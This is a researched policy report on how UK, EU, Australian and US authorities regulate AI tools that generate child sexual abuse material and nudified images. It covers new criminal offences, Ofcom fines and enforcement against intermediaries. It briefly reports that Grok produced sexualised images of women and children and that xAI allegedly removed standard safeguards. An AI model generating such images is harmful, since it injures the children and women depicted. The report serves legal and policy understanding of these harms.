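The UK Parliament has created offences aimed at the tools themselves, instead of relying on general rules about aiding and abetting. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A separate offence covers nudification tools.

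Before the Act, UK law already banned AI-generated CSAM but not models adapted to produce it, as the government acknowledges in a factsheet on the Act. Offenders were selling such models at a large profit, and the IWF found an anonymous web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. If police seized a computer that held one of these models but no images, they could not charge the owner with possessing the model.

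### Which of the two offences is in force

The nudification offence has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the image-generator offence has started. The UK government chooses when most of the Act takes effect, and it has started different sections on different days. In August 2026 the government's legislation website still marked the image-generator offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Ministers have since started other parts of the Act, including new pornography offences on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026).

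Only some sections of the Act took effect on 29 June. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide from May, wrongly gives that date as the start of the whole Act.

No charge under either offence was publicly known in early December 2026. The nudification offence was only five months old by then, and police had no official guidance on it until 15 October, when the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

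The image-generator offence does not cover anything done before it comes into force. But possession continues for as long as a person keeps the file, so anyone who still has an abusive model on that date will be breaking the law from then on.

### What prosecutors must prove

The image-generator offence covers making or adapting a "thing" for creating sexual images of children, or for helping someone to create them. It also covers possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use.

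A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The offence can therefore cover a downloadable model, or a website that generates images on its own servers without giving users a copy of the model. It can also cover the small add-ons that people use to specialise a model. These produce nothing by themselves, but the offence includes tools that only help to create the images.

Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone generated an image, and the Act does not expressly require them to show that the defendant knew what the tool was for. A person accused of possessing or supplying an image-generator has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. This defence might work for someone who downloaded a model with an innocent description from an ordinary website, but almost certainly not for someone who bought one on a forum for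 abusers, even if they never opened the file. Another defence covers people who received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

Neither defence is available to someone accused of making or adapting an image-generator. They would have to argue about what they made it for, and a court might require prosecutors to prove some kind of intent even though the Act does not mention it. Further defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom, and people working to prevent or investigate crime. The separate testing defence can protect organisations that ministers approve.

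In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the images that count include both realistic ones and the obviously artificial ones that UK law calls "prohibited" images. In Scotland, only photographs and images that look like photographs count. A tool that can make only cartoon abuse images could therefore be illegal to own in England but not under the Scottish version of the offence.

A company can commit the offence too. If it does so with the "consent or connivance" of a director or manager, that person is also guilty. Connivance roughly means knowing about the crime and letting it happen, so a director who was merely careless is not guilty. Kingsley Napley points out that, under section 250 of the Act, a company is also guilty when a senior manager commits any crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

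The offence applies to UK nationals and organisations formed under UK law anywhere in the world, so a British developer could not avoid it by moving abroad, nor could a company registered in London by renting foreign servers.

### The meaning of "made or adapted for use"

Many general-purpose image models could produce CSAM if their safeguards failed, so the scope of the offence depends on what it means to have "made or adapted" a tool for that use. A narrow reading would cover only people who built or changed a tool in order to produce CSAM, while a broad reading would also cover anyone who made a tool suitable for producing it, whatever their intent.

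In a factsheet, the UK government interprets the offence narrowly, saying it "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to produce abuse material. But courts apply the Act rather than the factsheet, and the wording of the offence includes neither "optimise" nor "specifically".

The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 gives the government's view some support. It defines an offensive weapon partly as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person". Courts treat a flick knife as made for causing injury, but not an ordinary kitchen knife, even though it can injure someone just as badly. If they treat AI models the same way, a general-purpose model will not count as an image-generator under the 2026 Act just because it can produce CSAM.

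The 1953 Act also covers an ordinary article that a person carries intending to hurt someone. The image-generator offence has no equivalent provision. A person who downloaded an unaltered general-purpose model and planned to make CSAM with it would probably not be guilty of possessing an image-generator. They would commit a different crime as soon as they made such an image.

Even on the narrow reading, courts will have to decide which changes to a model count. Training it on abuse images to make it better at producing them plainly counts. Removing its safety filter is less clear, because many people do this to make adult pornography. A model adapted to reproduce a particular child's face can also be hard to judge, because a relative might want it for family pictures and an abuser might want it for abuse images. The file alone might not show its purpose, so prosecutors would probably rely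 on messages, images on the same device or how a seller had advertised the model.

The Act does not require CSAM to be a tool's only or main use. A court could therefore convict someone who adapted a model to produce both adult pornography and CSAM. If that person gave the model to somebody who knew only about the adult pornography, it would still be an image-generator under the Act, but the new owner could use the defence of having no cause to suspect that it was one.

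### The separate offence for nudification tools

The government proposed the nudification offence on 23 February 2026, according to a memorandum from the Home Office and Ministry of Justice. The bill was already at a late stage in the House of Lords, and Ofcom had opened its investigation into Grok six weeks earlier. The offence covers tools for making fake intimate images of a person and differs from the image-generator offence in several ways.

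| | Image-generator offence | Nudification offence |
|---|---|---|
| Images the tool is for | Sexual images of children | Fake intimate images, as defined in an earlier offence about adults |
| Making, adapting or supplying the tool | Illegal | Illegal |
| Possessing the tool | Illegal | Not covered |
| How a court decides what the tool is for | The Act gives no test | By what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances |
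| Defence of not knowing what the tool was | Yes, for possession and supply | No |
| Defence of having taken precautions | No | Yes, if the defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Unconfirmed | Since 29 June 2026 |

The reasonable-person test makes it harder for an operator to avoid liability with a disclaimer. If a tool is advertised as able to undress any woman in a picture, a reasonable person would not believe the operator's claim that it is for entertainment, or only for altering photographs of the user.

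Parliament did not include this test in the image-generator offence. A defendant could argue that the offence must therefore depend on what the maker actually intended, since Parliament wrote an objective test when it wanted one.

The nudification offence is limited in how it applies to children because it takes its definition of a fake intimate image from section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), which brought section 66E into force on 6 February, describe it as an offence of creating a "purported intimate image of adult".

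Most nudification tools work on photographs of adults, so the nudification offence can cover them even when a user uploads a picture of a child. A tool built only for photographs of children may fall outside that offence and under the image-generator offence instead. If the image-generator offence is not yet in force, making or supplying such a tool may not yet be a crime under either offence, although using it to make an image is certainly a crime.

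### How the offences apply to four kinds of service

**General-purpose hosted models.** Because the definition includes services, a company like OpenAI or xAI cannot avoid the image-generator offence by keeping its model on its own computers. But under the narrow reading, it would probably have a good defence, since it made the model for many other purposes.

Courts might find it harder to judge a provider that knows its model regularly produces CSAM and leaves it unchanged. If a British court found that a provider had removed standard safeguards, as Virginia alleges xAI did, that would show that the provider had made abuse easier, but not necessarily that it had adapted the model for abuse.

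The nudification offence is a greater risk for such a provider, especially if it advertises sexual features. A court could decide that a reasonable person would see the service as a tool for making fake intimate images, even if it also had other uses. The provider would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent users from making such images without consent. Refusals, classifiers and bans like OpenAI's would be useful evidence. The Act does not specify whether a provider needs the best safeguards available, or how quickly it must fix a weakness that users have found.

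**Models altered for abuse.** The image-generator offence most clearly covers models that someone has trained on abuse images. Once it is in force, it would apply to the person who altered the model, anyone who sells it and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy, even on a private computer. Police could charge the owner after a search even if the owner had deleted every image, but the offence does not help them find the computer.

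A model altered for adult pornography is harder to classify. Kale and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a model may also be able to produce CSAM, and on the broad reading of "made or adapted" that ability might be enough to make it illegal. On the narrow reading, prosecutors would need evidence that whoever altered the model intended it to produce CSAM.

A website is not guilty of the image-generator offence merely for storing a file that a user uploaded, provided it did not know at the time that the file was an image-generator and it promptly removes or blocks the file once it knows. It does not have to search for such files. This protection is more generous than the defence for ordinary suppliers, because it covers a website that had cause to suspect a file but did not actually know what it was.

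Courts will have to decide when a large company "knows" and how quickly it must act, since the Act does not define "promptly". A detailed complaint from the IWF would probably give a company knowledge, but an automated warning that no employee has read might not. The knowledge requirement could discourage a website from using screening methods like the one the MIT researchers developed with Thorn, because after a positive result it could no longer claim ignorance.

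The protection for uploaded files covers only storage. If a website also runs an uploaded model on its own computers and sends the images to visitors, prosecutors could argue that it is supplying an image-generating service. A court would then have to decide how much of the protection still applies.

The Act also creates a heavier offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for people who run, maintain or moderate an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. Prosecutors would have to prove that intention, so the offence does not cover a merely careless host. In August, the official text also marked this offence as not yet in force.

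The nudification offence closely fits what foreign nudification sites do. An operator would struggle to deny the tool's purpose, and asking users to tick a box confirming that they have consent is unlikely to count as taking all reasonable steps. If the site advertised to pupils who wanted pictures of their classmates, prosecutors might also be able to show that it was made to produce images of children.

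It is much less clear whether a British court could try the operator. The provision on crimes abroad covers UK nationals and UK organisations, so it applies to a British person who runs the site from another country but not to a foreign company with foreign owners. Prosecutors could argue that the company supplies its tool in England whenever somebody there uses the site. The Act does not settle whether that is enough, and the same uncertainty applies to American providers such as xAI and OpenAI. Even if a court accepted the argument, police would have to identify the operator and persuade another country to hand them over.

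### The European Union

The EU is dealing with AI-generated CSAM through two kinds of law. A directive sets out what member states must criminalise through their own legislation. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in every member state and regulates the companies that supply and use AI systems. It relies mainly on fines, whereas people convicted of the British offences can go to prison.

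The European Commission proposed a revised directive on child sexual abuse in February 2024, partly to cover AI-generated material. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then took a position that would let people possess AI-generated CSAM for "personal use" (EU Reporter, 2025). In July 2025 the IWF (2025) called on lawmakers to close this "loophole".

That exception would matter most for downloadable models. Under the minimum EU rules, a person could generate abuse images on a private computer and keep them without committing a possession offence, though individual countries could pass stricter laws. In the UK, possessing the images is already illegal, even for personal use, and the Act extends the ban to the model itself once the image-generator offence takes effect.

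The EU's AI Act bans a short list of AI practices outright, but the original list did not include generating CSAM or nudification. Grok's images in January 2026 increased pressure to change the list, and that year EU lawmakers took up an amendment to add a ban. The IWF urged the EU to prevent people from generating this material and to preserve the systems companies use to detect CSAM.

In October 2026 the IWF was still calling for EU action, which suggests that the EU had not yet done everything the charity wanted. As of early December, it was unconfirmed whether the revised directive had become law or whether the AI Act's ban had taken effect. Even an adopted directive would not immediately make these tools illegal across the EU, because member states would first need time to change their own criminal law.

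## Reaching a nudification site abroad: Ofcom's fine on Itai Tech

Ofcom can act against a website without arresting anyone or proving a crime. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets it investigate and fine services that have a significant number of UK users, wherever their operators are based. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, the company behind a nudification site, a total of £55,000 for failing to check visitors' ages. Itai Tech paid and blocked UK visitors. Ofcom made no finding about the images the site produced.

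### The case against Itai Tech

Ofcom opened its investigation on 9 May 2025, as part of a wider programme on pornography sites, because the site did not appear to have effective age checks. On 24 June it sent Itai Tech a legally binding demand for information. The company did not reply, so Ofcom expanded the investigation to cover that failure, according to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025). Itai Tech supplied the information only after Ofcom issued provisional findings on 17 September.

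On 20 November Ofcom fined the company £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for ignoring the demand. Ofcom (2025) said that in setting the larger fine it took into account that Itai Tech had blocked UK internet addresses shortly after the investigation began. Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026, after the company paid.

Itai Tech broke section 81 of the Act, which is meant to stop children from seeing pornography. The section covers services that publish pornography themselves, and Ofcom applied it to a site that generates nude images. A nudification site with good age checks would comply with section 81 even if an adult customer used it to make a nude image from a photograph of a child. The customer would be committing a crime, but section 81 does not require the site to prevent it.

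It is unconfirmed whether the site still operates in other countries. Ofcom said in January that it would keep monitoring the service, which suggests the site was still online somewhere. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has also sued Itai Tech and other operators of nudification sites. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Chiu expected to win by default against Itai Tech and said 11 of the sites had shut down, at least in California. It is unclear whether Itai Tech's site was one of the 11.

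Itai Tech was on the UK company register, which may have made its fine easier to collect than a fine on a wholly foreign business. But BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that the company had recently applied to leave the register. If it closes, someone else could run the same site through a new company, and Ofcom might have to start again.

The block also does little for British children, because people in other countries can still upload their photographs to the site. The Online Safety Act protects people in the UK from what they might see, and Ofcom (2026) says the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. The new nudification offence goes further, because it can cover a UK company whose customers are all abroad.

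### From information demands to court orders

Ofcom's powers become more severe at each step. The table draws on Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026), in which it fined a pornography site, and on the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023).

| Step | What Ofcom can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Require a service, or anyone else who appears to have the information, to provide it, including documents held abroad | The demand must be proportionate |
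| Investigation | Test the site, gather evidence and issue provisional findings | The provider must have a chance to respond |
| Fine | Charge up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and add a daily penalty if the breach continues | The fine must be proportionate, and the provider can appeal |
| Recovery | Take legal action to collect an unpaid fine | The operator may be unknown or have no assets in the UK |
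| Service restriction order | Ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or other supporting businesses stop serving the site | The breach must be continuing, and the order must be a proportionate way to prevent significant harm in the UK |
| Access restriction order | Ask a court to make internet providers block the site in the UK | The same limits apply, and a service restriction order must have failed or be unlikely to be enough |

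Ofcom's power to demand information survived a major legal challenge in October 2026. The High Court rejected objections by Meta, TikTok and X to notices asking for detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the companies had argued, among other things, that the notices exceeded Ofcom's powers under the Act and that Ofcom had made up its mind in advance. The ruling strengthens Ofcom's position with companies that answer its letters, but it makes little difference to an operator who ignores them.

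Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026). Four of the sites had blocked UK users and three were running unchanged. Itai Tech's fine must be one of the two that were paid. The other is probably an £80,000 fine on a pornography company, which the law firm Reed Smith lists as paid by the end of September in its log of developments, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. That company also blocked UK users.

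Ofcom's first fine under the Act was £20,000, on the American message board 4chan, whose lawyer, Preston Byrne, said it had no intention of paying. Dawes told MPs that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) calls this an admission of defeat. In 4chan's own lawsuit against Ofcom, an American court had observed that collecting from a company with no presence abroad would probably mean going to court in the United States, where the company could seek protection. Byrne expects American judges to refuse to help Ofcom. He may be right, but the court did not rule on that question, and he has an interest in the outcome.

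As of early December 2026, no court order against a site's payment firms, advertisers or internet providers was publicly known. Payment firms can drop a site voluntarily, but Ofcom needs a court order to compel them. The closest known case concerned a suicide forum outside the UK. In January Ofcom said it was ready to seek an order quickly if any breach continued. The forum then blocked most UK users, and in July Ofcom (2026) announced that it had no legal routes left and could not seek a court-ordered block. *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that campaigners condemned the decision.

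Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom can begin the court process only while a site is breaking its duties. A site can therefore escape an order by blocking UK visitors, even though it could easily lift the block later. Once the site has complied or withdrawn, an unpaid fine alone is not enough to begin the process.

In his letter, Griffiths (2026, *Online Safety Act*) suggested that courts could make orders against sites that have withdrawn but might return, or that refuse to pay. One order could cover copies of a site that appear at new addresses, without a new hearing each time. Parliament could also let Ofcom itself require urgent temporary action, because court proceedings are rarely fast. A week earlier, the minister Lisa Nandy had acknowledged that there was "really a problem" with enforcement and signalled further regulation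 (Koopman, 2026, *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*).

### A £630,000 fine on an unknown person

In July 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography site £630,000 without finding out who ran it. The site had about 650,000 to 850,000 UK visitors a month in late 2025.

The Act lets Ofcom do much of its enforcement without knowing the operator's name. If no company controls a site, the person who controls it counts as the provider. Ofcom can also send its notices by email, and the law normally treats them as delivered after 48 hours. All of Ofcom's dealings with this operator went through a single email address.

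Ofcom's process worked at first. The operator had not answered Ofcom's questions about age checks, despite four messages between April and November 2025, but age checks appeared on the site eight days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation.

Ofcom then demanded the operator's name, the site's revenue and a list of any other services the operator ran. The operator replied that the site was a private project run by an individual outside the UK, and refused to give a name or a revenue figure. In January 2026 the operator replaced the age checks with a block on UK visitors.

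Ofcom fined the operator £600,000 for the four months without age checks and £30,000 for withholding information. It added £200 a day until the operator gave a name, for up to about two months. Ofcom had to set these amounts without knowing what the site earned.

The main fine was due on 8 September. Ofcom had closed the case three weeks earlier and has not announced any payment. If the two fines paid by October were those on Itai Tech and the other pornography company, the main fine was still unpaid.

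Refusing to give a name was probably cheaper than giving one. The refusal added at most about £42,000 to penalties that Ofcom had no obvious way to collect, while a name would have given Ofcom someone to sue for the other £600,000.

Ofcom warned in its decision that it might seek a court order if the operator did not pay. Griffiths's letter shows how weak that threat was, since the site had already blocked UK visitors. The operator was still breaching its duty to provide a name, and Ofcom could try to rely on that breach. But it would have to persuade a court that an order was needed to prevent significant harm in the UK. That is hard to argue about a site that most people there can no longer open.

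Ofcom made the site harder for British children to reach, which was the purpose of the rule. A nudification site could respond in the same way, by withdrawing from the UK, keeping its operator anonymous and continuing to sell abuse images elsewhere.

### The investigation of X

X cannot disappear so easily, because it has a known owner and a large business to protect. Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026, after Grok's account on the platform produced sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom asked much broader questions than in the Itai Tech case, including whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content, taken suitable steps to keep users from seeing CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, and removed such images quickly.

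These questions take longer to answer than whether a site has an age check. Ofcom reached provisional findings against Itai Tech in just over four months. It had reached none against X after nine months, when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October.

In that update, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could still see some pornography in certain circumstances. X fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it, so Ofcom set aside the questions about protecting children from pornography, without deciding whether X had broken the law. The investigation remained open, and Ofcom hoped to publish another update before the end of 2026.

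Ofcom could eventually ask a court to block X, but officials said in January that they would first have to clear a high bar (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*). A fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue is a more realistic threat to X than to an anonymous site. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that the aim was "not just fines or keeping score, but genuinely changing behaviours", and gave X as an early example of a company that had changed (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, 2026, *Oral evidence*). X did change, but Ofcom was only one of several sources of pressure on it in January.

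### Why Grok's own app fell outside the investigation

The investigation covers X but not xAI, even though xAI's model made the images. The Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines, services that publish pornography and services where users can see each other's content. A chatbot that fits none of these categories is outside the Act. On 3 February Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok tool, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*.

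The same image can therefore fall under different rules depending on where someone makes it. If a user asks Grok's account on X for an abuse image and the account posts it, X's duties on illegal content apply. If the user makes the image in Grok's own app and nobody else can see it there, those duties do not apply, although making the image is still a crime. A nudification site that returns each image only to the customer who ordered it benefits from the same gap.

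A standalone tool that can generate pornography still has to check its users' ages. In February Ofcom was considering a separate investigation of Grok's age checks, but it has not mentioned one in its later updates on the X case. Such an investigation would have the same weakness as the Itai Tech case, because it would examine who could use the tool and not what the tool would make.

Ofcom has more power once people share the images. In September 2026 it started an enforcement programme on intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. According to Reed Smith's log, several agreed to use hash matching and several others blocked UK users. In October Ofcom opened investigations into two more adult services. These actions don't stop a standalone tool from making new images.

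The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a way to close the gap. According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, they can make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences. These regulations could require a standalone service to prevent people from making CSAM, even if nobody shares it. The Act also creates an offence of making or supplying a chatbot that produces certain banned content.

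Ministers do not seem to have used the power yet. In October Ofcom declined to recommend new rules on chatbot content harmful to children, because new legislation might deal with it. Even with new regulations, Ofcom would have the same trouble collecting a fine from an unknown operator abroad.

### Australia's action against a British company

Australia already had a rule aimed at the images themselves. On 8 September 2025 its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, formally warned a UK-based company that ran two of the world's most-visited nudification sites (eSafety (2025)). The regulator withheld the company's name to avoid advertising it. The two sites had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and pupils had used them to make sexual images of their classmates.

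eSafety said the company had broken an industry standard by failing to take suitable steps to prevent the creation of child sexual exploitation material. The sites advertised features for sexualising schoolgirls. The company risked a penalty of up to A$49.5 million if it did not comply. By 27 November it had blocked Australian users from three services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company*. The regulator achieved this with a warning, without collecting a penalty.

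The British and Australian regulators relied on different rules, but each got a company to withdraw from one country. The three services that left Australia later returned under new owners and with age checks, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. eSafety did not say whether the new owners had also added safeguards against making abuse images of children, which was the original complaint.

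Australia's later cases look more like Ofcom's. In May 2026 the Australian regulator gave another popular service 14 days to introduce age checks, under new codes on sexual material. That service and two related ones withdrew from Australia until they had suitable checks. Another company promised to comply after receiving a similar order in June. By then, the seven nudification services most used in Australia had all withdrawn or taken steps to comply.

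Age checks may do more good here than they appear to, because many people who make these images are schoolchildren. A check that keeps a 14-year-old off a nudification site may also protect that child's classmates, but it does not stop an adult offender who passes it.

The Australian regulator has also put pressure on the businesses that help people find these tools. After it raised concerns, a large model-hosting website changed its terms and now requires people who upload models to reduce the risk that others will use them to make child sexual exploitation material (eSafety). If a nudification service ignores an order, the regulator can tell search engines to remove the service from their results. In mid-2026 the regulator was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their obligations.

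## Cutting off payments, hosting, advertising and app stores

An operator who hides from a regulator still has to get a web address, rent servers and collect money from customers. The businesses that provide these services, known as intermediaries, are often large companies with a reputation to protect. They can usually drop the operator without a court order, and they may know who the operator is.

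### What a nudification service needs from other companies

A service can replace most of its intermediaries, but each replacement costs it time, money or customers.

| Intermediary | What it provides | What happens if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar or registry | The site's web address | The address stops working; the operator can register another, but customers have to find it |
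| Web host or content delivery network | Computers that store the site and deliver its pages | The site goes offline or slows down until the operator finds another company |
| Sign-in service | A way to log in with an existing account | Visitors have to create a new account, and some will not bother |
| Payment firm | Card payments | The site loses sales until it finds another processor or persuades customers to pay in some other way |
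| Advertising network | New customers | Fewer people discover the service, but existing customers can return |
| Search engine | Visitors who do not know the site's name | The site depends more on links and word of mouth |
| App store | Downloads, and often payments too | New customers cannot install the app; the developer can submit it again under another name |
| Model-sharing website | Models and add-ons to download | The service cannot get new ones there, but its saved copies still work |

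Many nudification sites depend on services from large technology companies. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, inspected the source code of 85 such sites. Its report, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, describes signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Source code can't show whether those companies know what the sites do.

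Some of the sites also took card payments through PayPal or Coinbase, either directly or via an intermediary. An intermediary can hide the site from the payment firm, much as an app can hide its users from the company whose model it licenses.

### Traffic and income

The most recent estimate of traffic comes from *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies online harms. ISD identified 181 websites where people can upload a picture of a real person and get a nude version. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest site had 9 million. Someone who visits three sites probably counts three times, and many visitors may never make an image.

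An older count by Graphika, a network analysis company, found 24 million unique visitors to 34 services in September 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues. The two totals can't be used to measure how fast the trade has grown, because ISD's list is five times as long. The average per service was about 700,000 visitors in Graphika's count and 220,000 in ISD's, probably because ISD included many small sites.

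Income is harder to estimate because outsiders cannot see the payments. Indicator calculated that 18 of its 85 sites took in between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. The upper figure is seven times the lower one, so the estimate shows only that these sites take in millions of dollars a year. Even the upper figure is tiny for Amazon or Google, so they would lose very little money by refusing to serve these sites.

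### San Francisco's suit against the sites

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudification sites in August 2024, before he knew who many of them were. He told ABC7 News (*SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*) that his office traced the first ten sites partly by contacting the search and payment companies they used. In March 2025 the city amended its complaint to name some of the unknown owners. Ofcom never managed to name the owners of the anonymous pornography site it fined.

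Some domain registrars and registries also helped take the sites down, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By June 2025, ten sites were offline or inaccessible in California.

Briver LLC was the first defendant to settle. The city accused it of running two sites that let users make nude images of children as well as adults. Briver agreed to pay $100,000. Even by Indicator's lowest estimate, the average site it covered took in more than that in six months. The settlement's permanent injunction is more valuable than the payment. It forbids the company and its owners from running any site of this kind, and if they reopen under a new name, the city can go back to court without starting a new case.

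Chiu told Mantzarlis in February 2026 that the city had served eight defendants and that a second had settled. Besides Itai Tech, he expected to win by default against two other companies, and he was still trying to serve one person. He reported 11 closures, only one more than the city had announced eight months earlier. It is unconfirmed whether the court has since entered the default judgments. If it has, the city may still struggle to collect any money abroad, as Ofcom has.

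### Meta's suit and the advertisements

In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind a group of nudification apps. Meta filed the case in Hong Kong, according to its *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025), to stop the company from advertising the apps on Meta's platforms. A victory would therefore not close the apps or keep their advertisements off other websites.

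Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025), published a week later, linked companies other than Joy Timeline to the same apps. One app offered emotional support from an AI companion in its Apple and Google store descriptions, but nude images of real women in its social media advertisements.

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in March, mentions the lawsuit but gives no result. It is unconfirmed whether the Hong Kong court has ruled since then. By March, Meta had sent warning letters to 46 other companies and removed more than 344,000 advertisements for nudification apps in three months. It had also shared more than 5,500 web addresses with other companies through Lantern, the programme that OpenAI has joined.

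The number of removals shows how hard advertisers were trying, but not how many advertisements people saw. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted at least 9,156 advertisements on Meta's platforms since 10 September 2025, the month Meta sent the letters, all for just 11 tools. Meta says some advertisers use innocent pictures to get past its checks, and others quickly replace blocked web addresses with new ones.

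Even a perfect advertising ban would mainly hurt smaller services. The most popular ones rely on links from adult websites and have a steady stream of returning customers, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. A ban could still protect children by keeping the tools out of sight of teenagers who had never thought to look for them.

Some of the ads were themselves apparent CSAM. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 332 such ads that had run on Facebook and Instagram in 2026, some made from photographs of real children. The group's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 298 of them led to AI image or video apps in the Apple and Google stores. The group confirmed that the apps behind 182 of the ads could undress people or put them into sexual videos.

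Chiu (2026), in *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, demanded that Meta stop running such advertisements and explain how they had passed its review. A group had reported 129 advertisements to Meta while they were still running. Meta took at least a week to review the reports and replied that 73 of the advertisements broke no rules. It had also recorded 113 of 332 advertisements without mentioning children, mostly as breaches of its adult content rules. Apparent CSAM filed under adult nudity may never be reported to NCMEC.

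Meta removed the last 149 advertisements from its public archive within hours of hearing from the group, but dozens more ran over the following days. Chiu gave Meta 28 days from 9 September to respond, but whether Meta did so is unconfirmed.

### Pressure on payment firms and through them

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to payment firms and search companies, asking what they were doing about nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and urging them to commit to doing more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025) gives the examples of search companies filtering out links to nudification tools and payment firms refusing to process payments to people who sell access to those tools.

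The attorneys general asked for cooperation and announced no penalty for refusing. What the companies promised in reply is unconfirmed. A year later, ISD still listed weak oversight of payment systems and app stores among the reasons efforts against nudification tools fall short.

Payment firms forced a faster change at a large model-sharing website. Kamachee and colleagues describe such websites as a bottleneck, because a handful of sites supply many people with models to modify and build into apps. Users trained 446,000 add-ons on this site in 2024, by its own count.

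In May 2025 the site's card processor stopped serving it because of AI-generated sexual material. Within days the site banned AI models built to imitate real people, citing new laws and the demands of processors that might take over. It is unconfirmed whether the site can take ordinary card payments again.

The payment firms achieved in days what the site's critics had wanted for years, even though users moved thousands of the banned models to another host.

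### Nudification apps in the Apple and Google stores

The demand to remove Grok from the app stores in January 2026 drew attention to other apps available there. That month, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's stores and tested the apps it found on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* lists 64 different apps that could show a woman nude or in minimal clothing. Of these, 47 were in Apple's store and 55 were in Google's, including 38 that were in both.

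Later investigations kept finding more:

| 2026 | Apps found | What Apple did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47 in Apple's store, 55 in Google's | Removed 28, by its own count | Removed 31 |
| April | 18 of 46 search results in Apple's store, 20 of 49 in Google's | Removed 15 | Removed 7, with its review still under way |
| July | 8 in Apple's store, 5 in Google's | Removed 3 and told 4 others to fix violations | Gave no figure |
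| September | Apps promoted by the CSAM advertisements on Meta's platforms | Removed the last 3 of a group of near-identical apps | Suspended all the apps reported to it |

These numbers do not show whether the stores became safer over the year, because each investigation looked for something different. For the April figures, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined the top ten results for seven search terms that people looking for such apps might use. Both stores also showed advertisements for nudification apps beside some results and suggested search terms that led to more such apps. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors.

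The July figures come from warning letters that Chiu sent to both companies. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that he demanded the removal of 13 apps. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, Chiu wrote that California law forbids companies to support services that create deepfake pornography, and that Apple and Google take a share of in-app payments. Despite the headline, no court had issued an order to Apple.

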